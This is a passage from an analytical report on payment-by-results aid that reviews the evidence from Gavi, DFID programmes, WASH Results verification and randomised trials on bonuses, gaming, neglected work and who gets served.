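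Dykstra and colleagues found that Gavi's support had an effect of almost exactly zero for the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine, and the same was true for hepatitis B. Both vaccines were cheap and already in use, and in 2001 the diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis vaccine cost only about 10 cents a child. Gavi often supplied nearly all the doses a country needed, so governments cut back their own purchases to avoid having more doses than children. There were signs of a large effect for some newer and more expensive vaccines, but these were not statistically robust.

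This is weaker evidence about the performance payments than it may appear. Dykstra and colleagues tested Gavi's aid as a whole. Gavi spent $6.1 billion between 2000 and 2013, of which about $4.5 billion went on vaccines and only part of the rest on performance payments. In the early years, Gavi also offered the payments only to countries with coverage below 80%, so some countries near the income line could not have earned them. Dykstra and colleagues compared the richest of Gavi's recipients with slightly richer countries, and stressed that they could say nothing about the poorest countries, where Gavi may have done much more good.

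Clist quotes a more direct verdict by Gavi's own staff, from a paper for the alliance's December 2016 board meeting. They reviewed the countries that had qualified for performance payments since 2014 and concluded that the scheme had not achieved its aim of improving coverage and data quality. Instead, it had "largely served as a reward to countries with over 90% DTP3 coverage" for keeping it high. Countries paid in one year were likely to be paid again, and Burundi, Laos, Nicaragua, Rwanda, Sudan and Tanzania were among the regular recipients.

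Keeping coverage above 90% is an achievement, since a health service has to reach a new group of babies every year. These governments could have earned the payments without exaggerating. But most of them would probably have kept coverage high without them, and governments with low coverage had not responded to the offer. Clist thought the sums were too small to interest some of them.

### Exam results in Ethiopia and Rwanda

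DFID's contract with Ethiopia paid for each additional pupil who sat or passed the grade 10 exam. DFID paid for passes because it wanted better teaching as well as fuller classrooms. However, the exam was in effect graded on a curve, and no audit could have corrected this flaw in the contract. When examiners grade on a curve, they set the pass mark according to how that year's candidates perform, so roughly the same share passes whether the teaching is good or bad.

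If the share of pupils who pass is fixed, the number of passes can rise only when more pupils sit the exam, so the payment for passing was in effect a second payment for sitting. A school that taught its pupils better could raise its own pass rate, but only by lowering the rate at other schools, and the national rate would stay the same.

The pass rate rose markedly anyway in the 2014/15 school year, and DFID paid for the improvement. DFID's advisers and the team writing the completion report looked into the rise and attributed it to a change in how the National Exam Agency calculated pass rates statistically. Nothing in Clist's account suggests that the agency made the change to earn the money, but the sums at stake were large. About a million pupils sat the exam each year, so a rise of one percentage point would produce some 10,000 extra passes, worth between £500,000 and £1 million at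 the contract's rates.

The independent evaluators, Cambridge Education, found that they could not reasonably attribute the country's performance to the pilot. Clist reports that all twelve of their estimates of its effect on the pass rate were negative, and eight were statistically significant. The evaluators did not conclude that the pilot had done harm, because they could see no plausible way it could have. Their evidence was limited because DFID had introduced the pilot across the whole country at once and the data were poor. DFID ended the evaluation after the third year because the parties could not agree on a sound method. In its own completion report, DFID later called the pilot an apparent success but accepted that nobody could prove its impact.

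In Rwanda, DFID also paid for additional pupils who sat key exams. The Rwandan government proposed adding a payment for improvements in teachers' English, and DFID agreed. DFID made this payment even though the test results couldn't show whether teachers had improved. The later test was different from the earlier one, and different teachers took it in different conditions, so a higher score might have meant better English, an easier paper or a stronger group of teachers.

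The Rwandan evidence on exam completion is stronger than the Ethiopian evidence. The evaluators, Upper Quartile, had enrolment figures for each grade in 30 districts, so they could follow groups of children through school. A large group in one grade should lead to a large group of exam candidates a few years later, with or without a contract. They used this pattern to estimate how many pupils would have sat the exams if DFID had offered nothing.

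The evaluators tested their model by estimating it without five districts and then using it to predict the results in those five. The predictions were off by 1.4% to 7.8%. With the full data, they found that the contract had no consistent effect on completion. They were confident that the results DFID paid for at the end of primary and secondary school would have happened without the contract.

Clist regards this as some of the best evidence on payment by results between governments. He discloses that he was the quantitative lead on the evaluation, and he also spent a few days helping with the Ethiopian completion report. The model's errors were large enough that it could have missed a small effect, but it was unlikely to miss a large one.

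Both contracts also paid for pupils to sit an exam, which they can do without having learned anything. The designers of cash on delivery aid hoped publicity would protect the quality of learning, but Clist found little support for this in his interviews in Rwanda. A policy maker told him that the media were welcome to the results, but doubted that the country's journalists would use them properly.

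A pass rate can be a poor measure even where examiners do not grade on a curve. In its review of another programme, Big Results Now in Tanzania, DFID warned that the pass rate had swung sharply over five years, partly because test procedures had changed. A school could also raise its rate by holding weaker pupils back from the exam. DFID could have seen most of these problems before signing by asking how an exam board sets its pass mark. But Clist points out that many of the measures that failed had looked good at the time, sometimes to the leading advocates of payment by results.

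### Reproductive health in Pakistan

DFID's £38.5 million reproductive health programme in Pakistan aimed to strengthen rural services between 2012 and 2017. It worked through charities that ran social franchises, in which local providers offer services under a common brand and set of standards. DFID paid the charities according to three indicators of how many services they provided.

For several years the programme looked like a success. Its own data suggested that more people, especially in rural areas, were getting access to reproductive health care and using it. It met its targets and did well in DFID's annual reviews and in a 2015 mid-term review led by independent consultants.

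In 2016 Sophie Witter and colleagues published an evaluation that compared the programme's areas with control areas. On most indicators, the change since the programme began was no better than in the control areas, and on some it was worse. DFID said it was surprised, and commissioned further research to find out what had happened.

Both sets of findings can be accurate. If a franchise clinic attracts women from a nearby clinic, its own count rises but the number of women in the district who receive care stays the same. Services may also have been improving everywhere, in which case the programme's figures would have risen without it. Nobody has established which explanation is right. The evaluation also tested the programme as a whole, so the problem may be the franchise model rather than the method of payment.

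The consultants who gave the favourable review had no stake in the payments, but without a comparison area even an honest, independent reviewer can mistake a general improvement for the effect of a programme. Checking that each service took place would not have helped them tell the two apart.

### How much gaming was there?

Only one DFID contract collapsed because of suspected cheating. It funded a malaria voucher scheme in Tanzania, and the department terminated it in July 2014 "following suspicion of fraud". Clist thought that spending more on early verification might have exposed the problems sooner. No robust evaluation followed, so the scheme's effect on malaria is unknown.

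In 2018, Clist reviewed eight programmes and found that most had tried to detect gaming or cherry picking and had generally found no sign of either. He concluded that donors should worry less about fraud than about poor measures, which are more common and harder to notice. The Ethiopian and Rwandan contracts support his conclusion, since both paid for the wrong thing without anyone needing to cheat.

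But "no evidence of gaming" is a weaker finding than it sounds, because for most of the programmes, as Clist notes, the paid measure was the only record of success. Without another measure to compare it with, an evaluator cannot discover that the paid measure no longer tracks the goal. Gavi's results could be compared with household surveys, which revealed widespread over-reporting. Clist discusses the over-reporting mainly as a weakness of the measure, partly because it may have been unintentional. If any of it was deliberate, the largest programme in his review was also a case of gaming.

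The Tanzanian scheme is missing from the eight because its cancellation left nothing to evaluate. Clist could use only programmes with some evidence of what they had achieved, fewer than half of the total. He acknowledged that his conclusions would be skewed if evidence existed mainly for the successes.

Interviews with recipients cannot settle whether payment by results distorted their work, because few people would admit to giving in to bad incentives when asked about a contract that pays them. Staff at charities in the Girls' Education Challenge, a DFID fund for girls' schooling, told researchers that payment by results created perverse incentives, particularly to put the short term first. They said their own projects had not given in, although some had felt pressure from headquarters to do so.

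The size of the payments also matters, because a small bonus gives a recipient little reason to game the measure. The evaluators in Ethiopia and Rwanda blamed the lack of results partly on contracts that were too small or too short to prompt a response. A government that ignored its contract would not have gamed the measure either, so the absence of gaming under such contracts gives little reassurance to a donor considering the larger bonuses that cash on delivery requires.

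### Would ordinary aid have hidden these failures?

In its reply to the *Lancet* study, the Center for Global Development defended performance incentives against the conclusion, which some readers may have drawn, that officials in poor countries are corrupt and paying for targets is foolish. One argument for them is that a price for each result makes failure visible. Because Gavi had promised $20 for each additional child, Lim and colleagues could calculate how much it had overpaid. If Gavi had paid for refrigerators, fuel and nurses' salaries instead, it could have had a valid receipt for everything even if coverage had not risen.

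A similar argument applies to corruption. When a donor pays for inputs, an official can buy a generator at twice the market price and share the profit with the supplier, and the paperwork will be in order. If the donor pays only for vaccinated children, the inflated price comes out of the government's budget and the donor pays no more. To steal from the donor, the official would have to claim payment for children who do not exist, and a household survey has a fair chance of detecting that.

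The contracts did not expose the failures, although this defence is persuasive about what a results contract makes possible. The evidence came from surveys and control groups outside the contracts. Gavi had paid out $290 million by the time Lim and colleagues published their comparison, and DFID paid for better English and higher pass rates that may not have been real. The same evaluation in Pakistan would have produced the same result if DFID had funded the charities by grant. The Pakistani reviewers were also looking at results and still missed the problem.

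Clist found no evidence for advocates' hope that paying for results would give governments a reason to improve their data. Where donors relied on a country's standard data, as they did for Gavi and for the exams in Ethiopia and Rwanda, there were signs that the quality of the data had declined.

A donor can get the advantage the defence describes if it keeps a second source of data and refuses to pay when the two don't match. Gavi eventually moved towards this approach. By 2016, Burkina Faso and Ethiopia could not receive its performance payments because their official vaccination figures did not match WHO and UNICEF estimates.

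## How results are verified, and what verification costs

Researchers could test Gavi's figures against household surveys that already existed. A donor that pays for latrines or handwashing rarely has such surveys, so it has to pay someone to check what the recipient reports. DFID did this in WASH Results, a water, sanitation and hygiene programme that began in 2014 and paid only for verified results. Its suppliers were SNV, a Dutch development organisation, and two groups led by the charities Oxfam and Plan International. DFID hired the e-Pact consortium to verify their claims, and the consultancy Itad led that work.

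### From claim to payment

A round of verification often took about three months. e-Pact's *Verification in Practice #1* (2020) describes how verifiers started before the supplier made a claim, by judging whether its way of collecting data was likely to produce reliable figures. The supplier gave DFID a rough forecast of that quarter's claim so that officials could plan their spending. Verifiers in each country also visited some of the households the supplier had surveyed to check whether the answers were accurate.

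The supplier then submitted its claim, with evidence that had to meet agreed minimum standards. Anyone who inspected a latrine, for example, might have to photograph it and record its GPS coordinates. The verifiers looked for gaps and duplicates, asked questions, and often let the supplier send more evidence. After about a month they reported how much of the claim they could confirm. They did not normally recommend a payment, because e-Pact did not want the money at stake to influence the findings.

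At least a week later, DFID met the supplier and the verifiers, and the supplier could contest the findings. DFID could then pay in full, make a deduction, or hold money back until better evidence arrived. A supplier that had failed to prove a result could claim for it again in a later quarter. At the end of some rounds, the supplier and the verifiers met again, with no money at stake, to discuss what to do better next time.

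After a long drought put water points in Kenya out of action, DFID asked the verifiers for extra evidence to help it decide how much to pay. e-Pact's *Monitoring, Verification, and Evaluation Component of the WASH Results Programme* (2019) acknowledged a degree of conflict of interest, because the verifiers both checked results and advised DFID on what results would be acceptable.

### Three ways of checking

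| Method | What it can catch | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Auditing the recipient's monitoring system | Untrained staff, vague definitions, double counting, weak sampling plans | False or careless figures from a system that looks sound |
| Recounting a sample in the field | Missing latrines, broken pumps, interviews that nobody held | Results that leave no trace, and problems outside the sample |
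| An independent survey or trial | Inflated totals and, with a comparison group, changes that the programme did not cause | Anything the questionnaire leaves out |

WASH Results combined the first two methods. According to Itad's *WASH Results PbR Guidance Note* (2020), the verifiers relied largely on the suppliers' own data and collected some themselves. e-Pact's *Verification in Practice #2* (2020) explains how the verifiers audited the monitoring systems. They rated each of five areas red, amber or green. The areas included staff training, the definition of each indicator, and steps for spotting fraudulent data. Later audits mostly returned to areas rated red or amber.

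The two methods worked best together. One supplier earned its largest payments from a household sanitation survey that covered only 10 to 20 households in each community. The verifiers saw that interviewers could, on purpose or by accident, choose households in the middle of a village, where sanitation might be better. They plotted the GPS coordinates on satellite maps and found that some interviewers had not followed their sampling instructions. The supplier appointed new interviewers and repeated some of the surveys.

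This kind of error can be large even if every answer is true. Suppose 60 of a village's 100 households live near the centre and 90% of them use a latrine, while only 50% of the 40 outlying households do. The true figure is 74%, but a survey of only the centre would report 90%. A supplier with a target of 75% would appear to have passed comfortably.

DFID could have used independent surveys instead. According to DFID (2016), the suppliers strongly opposed this at a meeting in March 2016. They argued that a second set of interviewers would add significant cost and know less about local conditions, and that collecting data helped them build trust with local partners. They also thought it risky to let someone else measure the results that determined their income. That last argument is weak from a donor's point of view, because a donor worries about suppliers measuring the results that determine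 their own income. SNV later wrote that verification had confirmed that some of its own interviewers did not do their work properly, perhaps to save time.

An accurate count of a poor measure is still a poor guide to results, whoever does the counting. Having an auditor check every certificate in Ethiopia would not have made exam passes a better guide to teaching. Similarly, WASH Results had a target of "reaching" 9.3 million people with hygiene promotion, although DFID expected only 10% to 15% of them to adopt hygienic habits. Verifiers could have confirmed all 9.3 million and still told DFID very little about handwashing. "Reached" also had no accepted definition, so each implementing partner agreed its own with the verifiers. In Kenya this led to difficulties over how many people a radio broadcast had reached.

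A survey can also be accurate but too narrow. In Bangladesh and Pakistan, 99% of the people who had gained latrines were still using them, but the survey covered only those people. As e-Pact pointed out, it could not show how many of their neighbours had no latrine, which matters because one household's poor sanitation can make the people next door ill.

### What verification improved and what it cost

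Verification made the suppliers better at monitoring their own work. e-Pact found steady improvement from one system audit to the next, especially in how suppliers measured outcomes. The verifiers questioned the "multipliers" that suppliers used to convert a count of facilities or broadcasts into a number of people, and the estimates became more reliable. SNV started checking its evidence against the verifiers' criteria before submitting it. WaterAid's Pakistan office began using spot checks in its grant-funded projects, but few of Oxfam's partners applied the higher standards to their other work.

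The verdict warrants some caution because the evaluators and the verifiers belonged to the same consortium, and the verifiers did the audits themselves. Still, the suppliers mostly agreed with it while complaining about the work involved.

A donor may not need payment by results to get this benefit. DFID had already paid for independent verification in a UNICEF water and sanitation programme whose payments did not depend on results. In the successor programme, only a small part of the money depended on results. Itad's *ASWA II IMV Learning Brief* (2021) describes how verifiers in that second programme reviewed UNICEF's monitoring each year, using interviews, field visits and a set of 17 questions.

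The direct cost of verifying WASH Results looks modest. DFID's contract with e-Pact was worth £3.46 million, or about 4.6% of the £75.5 million in the original supplier contracts. The e-Pact contract also covered the evaluation, so verification alone cost DFID less. But the figure excludes what suppliers spent on gathering evidence, and the evaluators did not receive the data needed to calculate this.

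Verification took more work than the suppliers had expected or budgeted for. Some staff worked nights and weekends, and a few left, though a tight deadline for building latrines and water points also contributed. When verifiers asked for more information, teams sometimes had to go back to the same villages. In Pakistan, most households could expect between three and six visits to check their latrines, often from strangers. The research institute that was supposed to help Oxfam's group learn from the programme found that monitoring displaced some of its research.

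Some of the evidence that took the most work was for activities, such as training sessions and local sanitation plans. Two suppliers had included these in their contracts partly to get some money early. SNV's evidence for them sometimes ran to thousands of pages and had little use after the verifiers approved it. e-Pact concluded that DFID could have paid for such activities through an ordinary grant without weakening the incentive to deliver results.

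Verification has also been a problem for the World Bank's health schemes. Clist quotes a 2016 description of verification in many schemes in poorer countries as "extremely heavy, costly, intensive", which raised doubts about whether the schemes could sustain it.

Technology may bring the cost down. Some WASH Results teams replaced paper questionnaires with mobile phones, and participants at the 2016 meeting suggested putting sensors in hand pumps. A sensor can show that a pump is working, but someone still has to ask what people do with the water. Suppliers were also wary of trying new kinds of evidence when their income depended on the results, and Marc Faux of Plan asked whether they wanted to be creative or to get paid.

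### Designing the checks too late

Much of this burden came from bad timing. The suppliers' contracts began in April 2014, and they had until the end of 2015 to give millions of people access to latrines or clean water. DFID signed the verifiers' contract only in May, and the verifiers took until September to work out with the suppliers what evidence to require. By then, the suppliers had set their prices and started work.

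Oxfam's group had assumed that its existing monitoring in Kenya would be good enough, but it was not. In some places, the group had surveyed one set of communities at the start and then worked in others, so it had no baseline to measure progress against. The suppliers also settled many of the outcome indicators after setting up the systems to measure them. As those systems changed, the verifiers had to keep revising their checks, and suppliers complained that the standards kept changing. Uncertainty about verification had also discouraged some private firms from bidding.

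Participants at the 2016 meeting widely agreed that a programme like this needs a preparatory phase, with some early payment to suppliers. Estimates of its length ranged from three to nine months. DFID similarly planned to give ordinary aid for the first 18 months of a rural water programme in Mozambique while it agreed indicators with the government. A comparable programme in Tanzania had to delay its results payments because the baseline data were too poor to verify progress.

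### Was verification supposed to be cheaper?

Advocates of payment by results expected checking to cost less than ordinary aid administration. Owen Barder and colleagues argued in 2014 that a focus on results "need not be more expensive" than the detailed input tracking it replaces. Birdsall and Savedoff also expected it to lead to better education data.

Clist compared both forecasts with DFID's programmes and called the optimism naïve. Staff often regarded verification as a substantial cost with few benefits. It was typically done separately and gave the donor enough confidence to pay, which may be why he saw no improvement in governments' own data. He added that verification may be like insurance, which seems a waste of money until something goes wrong.

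Nobody had properly compared the cost of verification with the cost of tracking inputs, so his finding does not prove that verification costs more. But WASH Results shows why the expected saving may not appear. Barder's argument depends on people tracking results instead of inputs. DFID stopped asking its suppliers to account for spending line by line, and they valued that freedom. Most of the local organisations that did the work, however, were still on grants and had to keep reporting their spending and activities in addition to having their results checked.

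The improvement in WASH Results was in charities' monitoring systems, so it is consistent with the lack of any gain in official data. e-Pact found that the programme did little to strengthen government systems, although officials got more credible sanitation figures for the places where it worked. A ministry will keep benefiting only if it can produce such figures itself after the verifiers leave.

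Accounts differ more sharply on the charities' own data. Clist reports that DFID's 2016 review of WASH Results found the regular cycles of checking expensive and saw no improvement in data quality, but e-Pact later described clear progress. Both could be right if most of the gain came from fixing a supplier's monitoring system and little from rechecking its figures every quarter. DFID was moving towards lighter checks that focused on the systems.

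### Can audits deter inflated claims?

Verification can also discourage false claims before anyone makes them, but that depends on what happens to a recipient who gets caught. Suppose a recipient can gain 100 by inflating a claim, and audits catch one inflated claim in ten. If the donor simply takes the 100 back, the recipient still keeps it nine times out of ten, and cheating is worth 90 on average. To make cheating unprofitable, the total penalty F, including repayment, must satisfy

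0.1 × F > 100

so F must exceed 1,000. The recipient would have to repay the 100 and pay a fine of more than 900. If audits caught half of all inflated claims, a total of just over 200 would be enough. A recipient that dislikes risk, or fears for its reputation, would need less deterring.

A donor can deter exaggeration with a smaller penalty if it applies the error rate found in a sample to the whole claim. Suppose a supplier builds 1,000 latrines and claims 1,200. A verifier who checks 120 of the claimed latrines at random will find, on average, that 20 do not exist. If the donor withholds payment only for those 20, the supplier is still paid for 180 latrines it never built. If the donor instead cuts the whole claim by a sixth, it pays for 1,000, and the supplier gains nothing on average by exaggerating. This works for latrines, which a verifier can inspect, but much less well for training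 sessions held last year.

The same arithmetic applies to risk-based verification, which Clist mentions as a possible answer to the cost of checking health schemes. It concentrates checks on the clinics most likely to overclaim. If inspectors catch half of the inflated claims at those clinics but only one in fifty elsewhere, the penalty needed to deter a false gain of 100 must exceed 200 at the high-risk clinics and 5,000 at the others. A clinic that knows it is low-risk also knows it is unlikely to be caught, so a donor using this method should still make some surprise visits everywhere.

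Donors rarely impose penalties on anything like this scale. In WASH Results, the usual sanction was to deduct or delay payment for results that a supplier could not prove. When the sanitation supplier later failed the map checks in some communities, the verifiers lowered the number of people they confirmed, but DFID still paid the full amount because the supplier had exceeded its target.

One reason for leniency is that inflated claims are often honest mistakes. Nobody could be sure whether interviewers had stayed in the middle of a village to improve the results or to avoid walking further. A tenfold penalty for such an error could ruin a small charity, and the threat of one would lead careful organisations to raise their prices or decline to bid. Donors also have little power to collect fines from governments, and if they recover the money by cutting aid, patients and pupils may suffer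 for what officials did.

Donor officials have their own reasons to pay even when targets are missed. Clist notes that DFID's country offices did not want to lose control of unspent money, and that staff on a family planning programme in Kenya found results contracts hard to reconcile with pressure to spend the budget on time. Separately managed funds seem to have been stricter about withholding payment. Charities in the Girls' Education Challenge believed that DFID would not pay them if they missed their targets. The Global Partnership on Output-Based Aid, which also had British funding, paid out a smaller share of its budget in its early energy pilots because some partners had not delivered.

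## What happens to work that is not paid for

Verification covers the results a donor pays for, so it will not usually show whether a recipient has neglected other tasks, passed over people who are hard to help, or put off work whose benefits would come only after the contract ends. To detect neglected tasks, an evaluator needs records of work the bonus does not reward, both from recipients who can earn the bonus and from similar recipients who get the same funding without one. To detect whether people were passed over, the evaluator needs to know who was eligible as well as who was served. Neglect of long-term work may show up in spending on things that last, or in results after the payments stop.

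### Village grants in Indonesia

From 2007 an Indonesian government programme gave villages yearly grants, averaging $8,500 in the first year and $13,500 in the second. Elected village committees could spend the money on anything that might improve 12 indicators of maternal and child health and schooling, such as immunisations and school attendance.

Olken, Onishi and Wong (2014), in *Should Aid Reward Performance?*, used a lottery to divide 264 subdistricts, each with about 12 villages, into three groups: one got no grants, one got grants without a bonus, and one got grants with a bonus. From the second year, villages in the bonus group competed with their neighbours for a fifth of their subdistrict's money. They earned 100 points for a birth with a trained attendant, 12 for a prenatal visit and 2 for a child's weight check.

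Both kinds of grant came with the same total funding, monitoring and scoring, so a difference between the two groups should be due to the bonus. The researchers surveyed about 12,000 households in each round, separately from the programme's own data. The table shows what the bonus added to the effect of a plain grant.

| Outcome | After 18 months | After 30 months |
|---|---|---|
| Paid health indicators | +0.041 | +0.026 |
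| Paid education indicators | +0.027 | +0.003 |
| Unpaid health indicators | +0.018 | +0.010 |
| Unpaid education indicators | +0.007 | −0.011 |
| Newborn deaths per 1,000 births | 0 | +14 |

All the figures except deaths are averages in standard deviations, a measure of how widely results vary. A gain of 0.04 would move a household in the middle of the range past fewer than 2% of the others. Only the early gain in paid health indicators and the later difference in newborn deaths are statistically significant, and the health gain only by a lenient standard. By 30 months, the villages that received grants without the bonus had largely caught up on health, so the bonus seems mainly to have made the improvement happen sooner.

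The unpaid indicators included family planning, treatment of illness, high school enrolment and child labour. The bonus did not make any group of indicators significantly worse, and after 18 months children in the bonus villages were doing slightly less paid and household work. Across all the unpaid indicators, the average effect at 30 months was 0.001, with a margin of error of about 0.02. An appreciable general decline would have shown up in this average, though the average could hide a fall in one service.

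Newborn deaths are the exception. After 30 months, plain grants had reduced newborn mortality by about eight deaths per thousand births, but grants with a bonus had not reduced it. The gap between the two groups was 14 per thousand, larger than the death rate of 13 per thousand before the programme. The gap remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested, but it rests on few cases. The bonus group had 14 newborn deaths, ten of them within a day of birth.

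Midwives may have done more of the visits and weighings that earned points but taken less care over each. Olken and colleagues found no fall in the share of required steps that midwives completed, but a midwife can complete every step and still miss a problem. Alternatively, better care during pregnancy may have prevented miscarriages, so that more fragile babies survived until birth. Births before 37 weeks were about three percentage points more common in the bonus group and accounted for 80% of the extra deaths. This fits the second explanation, but early births could also result from worse care. The researchers could not tell which explanation was right because many very early miscarriages go unreported or unnoticed.

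The bonus did not generally lead villages to inflate their figures. After 18 months, the programme's records matched the household survey better in the bonus villages than in the others, perhaps because people took more care over records that affected their funding. One possible exception is that more children in the bonus villages had a record of a tuberculosis vaccination but no scar from it.

The experiment could not test whether scoring itself distorts work, because villages with plain grants also received scores and discussed them with their neighbours. If the scores drew attention away from work that was not paid for, that could have happened in both groups.

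### Clinics in Zimbabwe and schools in China

In Zimbabwe, the World Bank's fund for health results paid for some clinic services and not others. Clist cites a 2016 review by Kandpal, which reported no fall in the number of cases treated for any of the unpaid services investigated. He considers this particularly strong evidence because the evaluators had good data on the tasks that staff might have neglected. However, the paid services did not improve much, and clinics that hardly respond to a bonus have little reason to neglect other work.

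The conflict between paid and unpaid work was more obvious in Chinese schools. *Effectiveness of provider incentives for anaemia reduction in rural China* (Miller, Luo and colleagues, 2012) reports a randomised trial in 72 rural primary schools, which tested whether information, subsidies and incentives for school principals reduced anaemia among pupils. A principal who wants to earn such an incentive may have to take money and staff time for better meals from the budget that also pays for lessons.

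*Do You Get What You Pay For with School-Based Health Programs?* (Sylvia, Luo and colleagues, 2013) examined how a school-based health programme affected pupils' academic performance. It compared a version that offered schools only information and subsidies with one that offered the same information and subsidies but also paid principals according to how common anaemia was in their school.

In his doctoral dissertation, *Managerial Incentives in Public Service Delivery*, Sylvia reported that resources moved away from education, but pupils' scores on standardised exams were not significantly lower after one year. One year may be too short for any damage to appear, or the schools may have cut things that did little for learning. In either case, the payment changed how principals divided their resources.

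Sylvia also found that the conflict was lopsided. Well-nourished children learn more easily, so rewarding principals for test scores also gives them a reason to deal with anaemia, while rewarding them for reducing anaemia gives them no comparable reason to improve teaching. In the incentive model's terms, test scores fit the two goals together better than anaemia did. He suggested that stronger academic incentives, and explaining how nutrition affects learning, might be enough to get schools to carry out the health programme with less harm to lessons.

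### Exam prizes for Kenyan teachers

In 1998 and 1999, the Dutch charity International Child Support offered prizes to teachers in western Kenya whose pupils did well in district exams. All upper-grade teachers in a winning school received prizes, such as suits, tea sets and bed linen, worth between 21% and 43% of a typical month's salary. In *Teacher Incentives*, Glewwe, Ilias and Kremer (2010) compared 50 primary schools chosen at random for the scheme with 50 similar schools outside it.

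To discourage schools from pushing weak pupils out before the exam, the charity counted every pupil enrolled at the start and gave a very low mark to anyone who missed a paper. In most subjects this mark was 15 out of 100, while guessing would probably have earned about 25.

In the second year, the schools in the scheme scored 0.22 standard deviations higher on the charity's formula. Most of the gain came from getting more pupils to sit the exam. Averaged over seven subjects, an absent pupil counted for about 13 marks, whereas pupils who sat the exam averaged 38. Each extra candidate therefore added about 25 marks to the school's total. The share of pupils taking part rose by seven percentage points, which raised the school average by

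0.07 × 25 ≈ 1.8 marks

The 59% of pupils who sat the exam also did better, by about 1.7 marks each, which added

0.59 × 1.7 ≈ 1.0 mark

Nearly two-thirds of the improvement was due to attendance on exam day. The dropout rate, which the charity had hoped to reduce, did not change.

Teachers were still absent about a fifth of the time and did not set more homework, but they held more revision sessions outside normal hours. Pupils' marks rose on the district exam, which was nearly all multiple choice, but not on a separate exam that carried no prizes. In the second year, the separate exam mostly required pupils to write their own answers. The estimates were too imprecise to show that the effects on the two exams differed, though pupils in the scheme did relatively better on the multiple-choice questions within the separate exam.

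Glewwe and colleagues found no sign that broader learning had suffered. The teachers apparently added revision sessions without giving up anything that the researchers measured. In a survey about the scheme, 75% of the teachers said they had responded by setting more homework, but their pupils reported no more homework than pupils elsewhere. Interviews with recipients may therefore exaggerate the benefits of payment by results as well as hide its distortions.

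### Why the results differ

A bonus need not displace other work if people have time or money to spare. After 18 months, Indonesian midwives in the bonus group worked 3.2 hours (12%) more over three days than those in villages with plain grants. Village committees in the bonus group spent a smaller share of their grants on school supplies and more on health, yet households were no less likely to receive uniforms. Olken and colleagues thought the committees had probably bought the uniforms more efficiently. These findings support Neal's argument that a bonus does less harm where there is slack.

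A bonus may not improve the work a donor cares about, even when workers have room to do more of it. Kenyan teachers had plenty of room to increase their attendance but did not. Holding revision sessions and getting pupils to sit the exam were more direct ways to win a prize.

The effect on unpaid work also depends on whether paid and unpaid tasks help each other or compete for resources. Once a midwife has travelled to a village, seeing another patient takes little extra effort, even if the visit earns no points. A Chinese school that buys more meat or iron supplements has less to spend on other things. In Kenya, the exams showed no sign that practising multiple-choice questions helped or harmed deeper learning.

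Incentives also differ in strength. The Indonesian bonus was a fifth of a village's average grant and went into the next year's budget, not to individuals. Olken and colleagues warned that a larger bonus might have had the harmful effects they were looking for. *Can Bureaucrats Really Be Paid Like CEOs?* (Luo, Miller and colleagues, 2015) found that large incentives for school administrators in China reduced anaemia but small ones did not. Keeping incentives small to avoid distorting a school's work may therefore also make them ineffective.

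A complicated formula can weaken an incentive further. Clist points to health schemes in Afghanistan and Cameroon where the rules were too complex for the money on offer. Even a simple measure may have no effect if staff do not think the payment is worth the effort of understanding the measure. The Indonesian programme gave villagers simple spreadsheets to help with the formula.

However, stronger incentives do not always lead to narrower work. In India, Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2009) found that paying teachers for test scores also improved pupils' results in unpaid subjects and on unfamiliar questions designed to test understanding. Glewwe and colleagues suggested that Kenyan teachers, who shared in a modest school-wide prize, may have looked for easy ways to raise the score, whereas strong individual incentives may have made it worthwhile to teach better. They could not rule out other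 explanations, such as that Indian teachers had different training or that practice at taking tests helped pupils with the unfamiliar questions.

### Who gets served

The Employment Fund in Nepal, which DFID supported between 2010 and 2015, paid training providers when their trainees had jobs three and six months later. It paid more for trainees from disadvantaged groups. According to Clist, Chakravarty and colleagues evaluated the project in 2016, found no obvious evidence of cherry picking, and suggested that the larger payments had discouraged it.

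The project also raised employment outside farming by 15 to 16 percentage points, and monthly income by about $12 from a starting point of about $17. Women gained more than men. But the evaluators compared the whole project with no project at all, so they could not tell whether paying by results did better than funding the same training through a grant, or whether a grant-funded provider would have taken on more or fewer disadvantaged trainees.

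A simple example, with invented numbers, shows what higher fees can and cannot do. Suppose training anyone costs $100 and the donor pays $200 for each job. A provider expects to make

0.8 × $200 − $100 = $60

on a man with an 80% chance of finding work. On a woman with a 50% chance, it would only break even. A fee of $320 for women would make the two equally profitable. But if some women have a 60% chance and others 40%, the provider now expects to make $92 on the first and $28 on the second. The higher fee has removed the reason to prefer men and left a reason to choose the most employable women. An evaluator who counted only how many women enrolled would miss this.

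British charities have reported less encouraging experiences. Clist cites a 2014 paper for Bond in which Longhurst and O'Donnell described cases where payment by results had reduced attention to marginalised groups. Clist treats such reports as valuable but sporadic. Charities have an interest in easier contracts, and a collection of cases cannot show how common the problem is. Still, charity staff may know which villages they decided not to enter, which a survey of the people a project served would miss.

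A payment scheme can also favour better-off places even when no recipient chooses whom to serve. The Indonesian programme tried to avoid this by having villages compete only with others in the same subdistrict. Poorer villages received no less bonus money than richer ones, and remote villages received more. Olken and colleagues calculated that if every village had competed with every other, poorer villages would have received significantly less in the first year. Within villages, they found no significant change in how benefits were divided between poor and better-off households.

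### Giving up the long term

The Indonesian villages with the bonus spent, if anything, slightly more of their grants on durable health items than villages without the bonus. The researchers had expected them to spend less, because good results in one year increased the next year's grant, which gave committees a reason to prefer quick returns to equipment or buildings that would last.

In Kenya, the schools' advantage on the prize formula disappeared in the year after the scheme ended. Some of the gain in exam marks may have lasted, but the researchers had lost track of too many pupils to tell. Other programmes in the same area had produced lasting gains in learning. Glewwe and colleagues acknowledged that teachers might have invested more in long-term learning if the scheme had been permanent.

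These findings are only weak reassurance about the short-term pressure that charity staff described in the Girls' Education Challenge. The Indonesian villages expected another grant the following year, whereas a charity on a fixed contract may expect no further payment and so have less reason to spend on anything that will help later.

### Workers' effort and motivation

Aid programmes provide little evidence on whether payment erodes motivation, and the clearest negative result does not involve people working less.

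*Financial Incentives, Efforts, and Performances in the Health Sector* (Huillery and Seban, 2021) compared health facilities in the Democratic Republic of Congo that received a fee for each service with others that received fixed payments. The randomised trial covered 152 facilities in Haut-Katanga province in 2011 and 2012, according to *The Impact of Fee-for-Service Schemes on Health Service Utilization*, a summary by J-PAL, the research network that ran the trial. The fee was meant to bring in more patients, but the use of services fell slightly. An earlier version of the study, *Money for Nothing?* (2017), reported that people used less curative and postnatal care, and that newborns' health was slightly worse.

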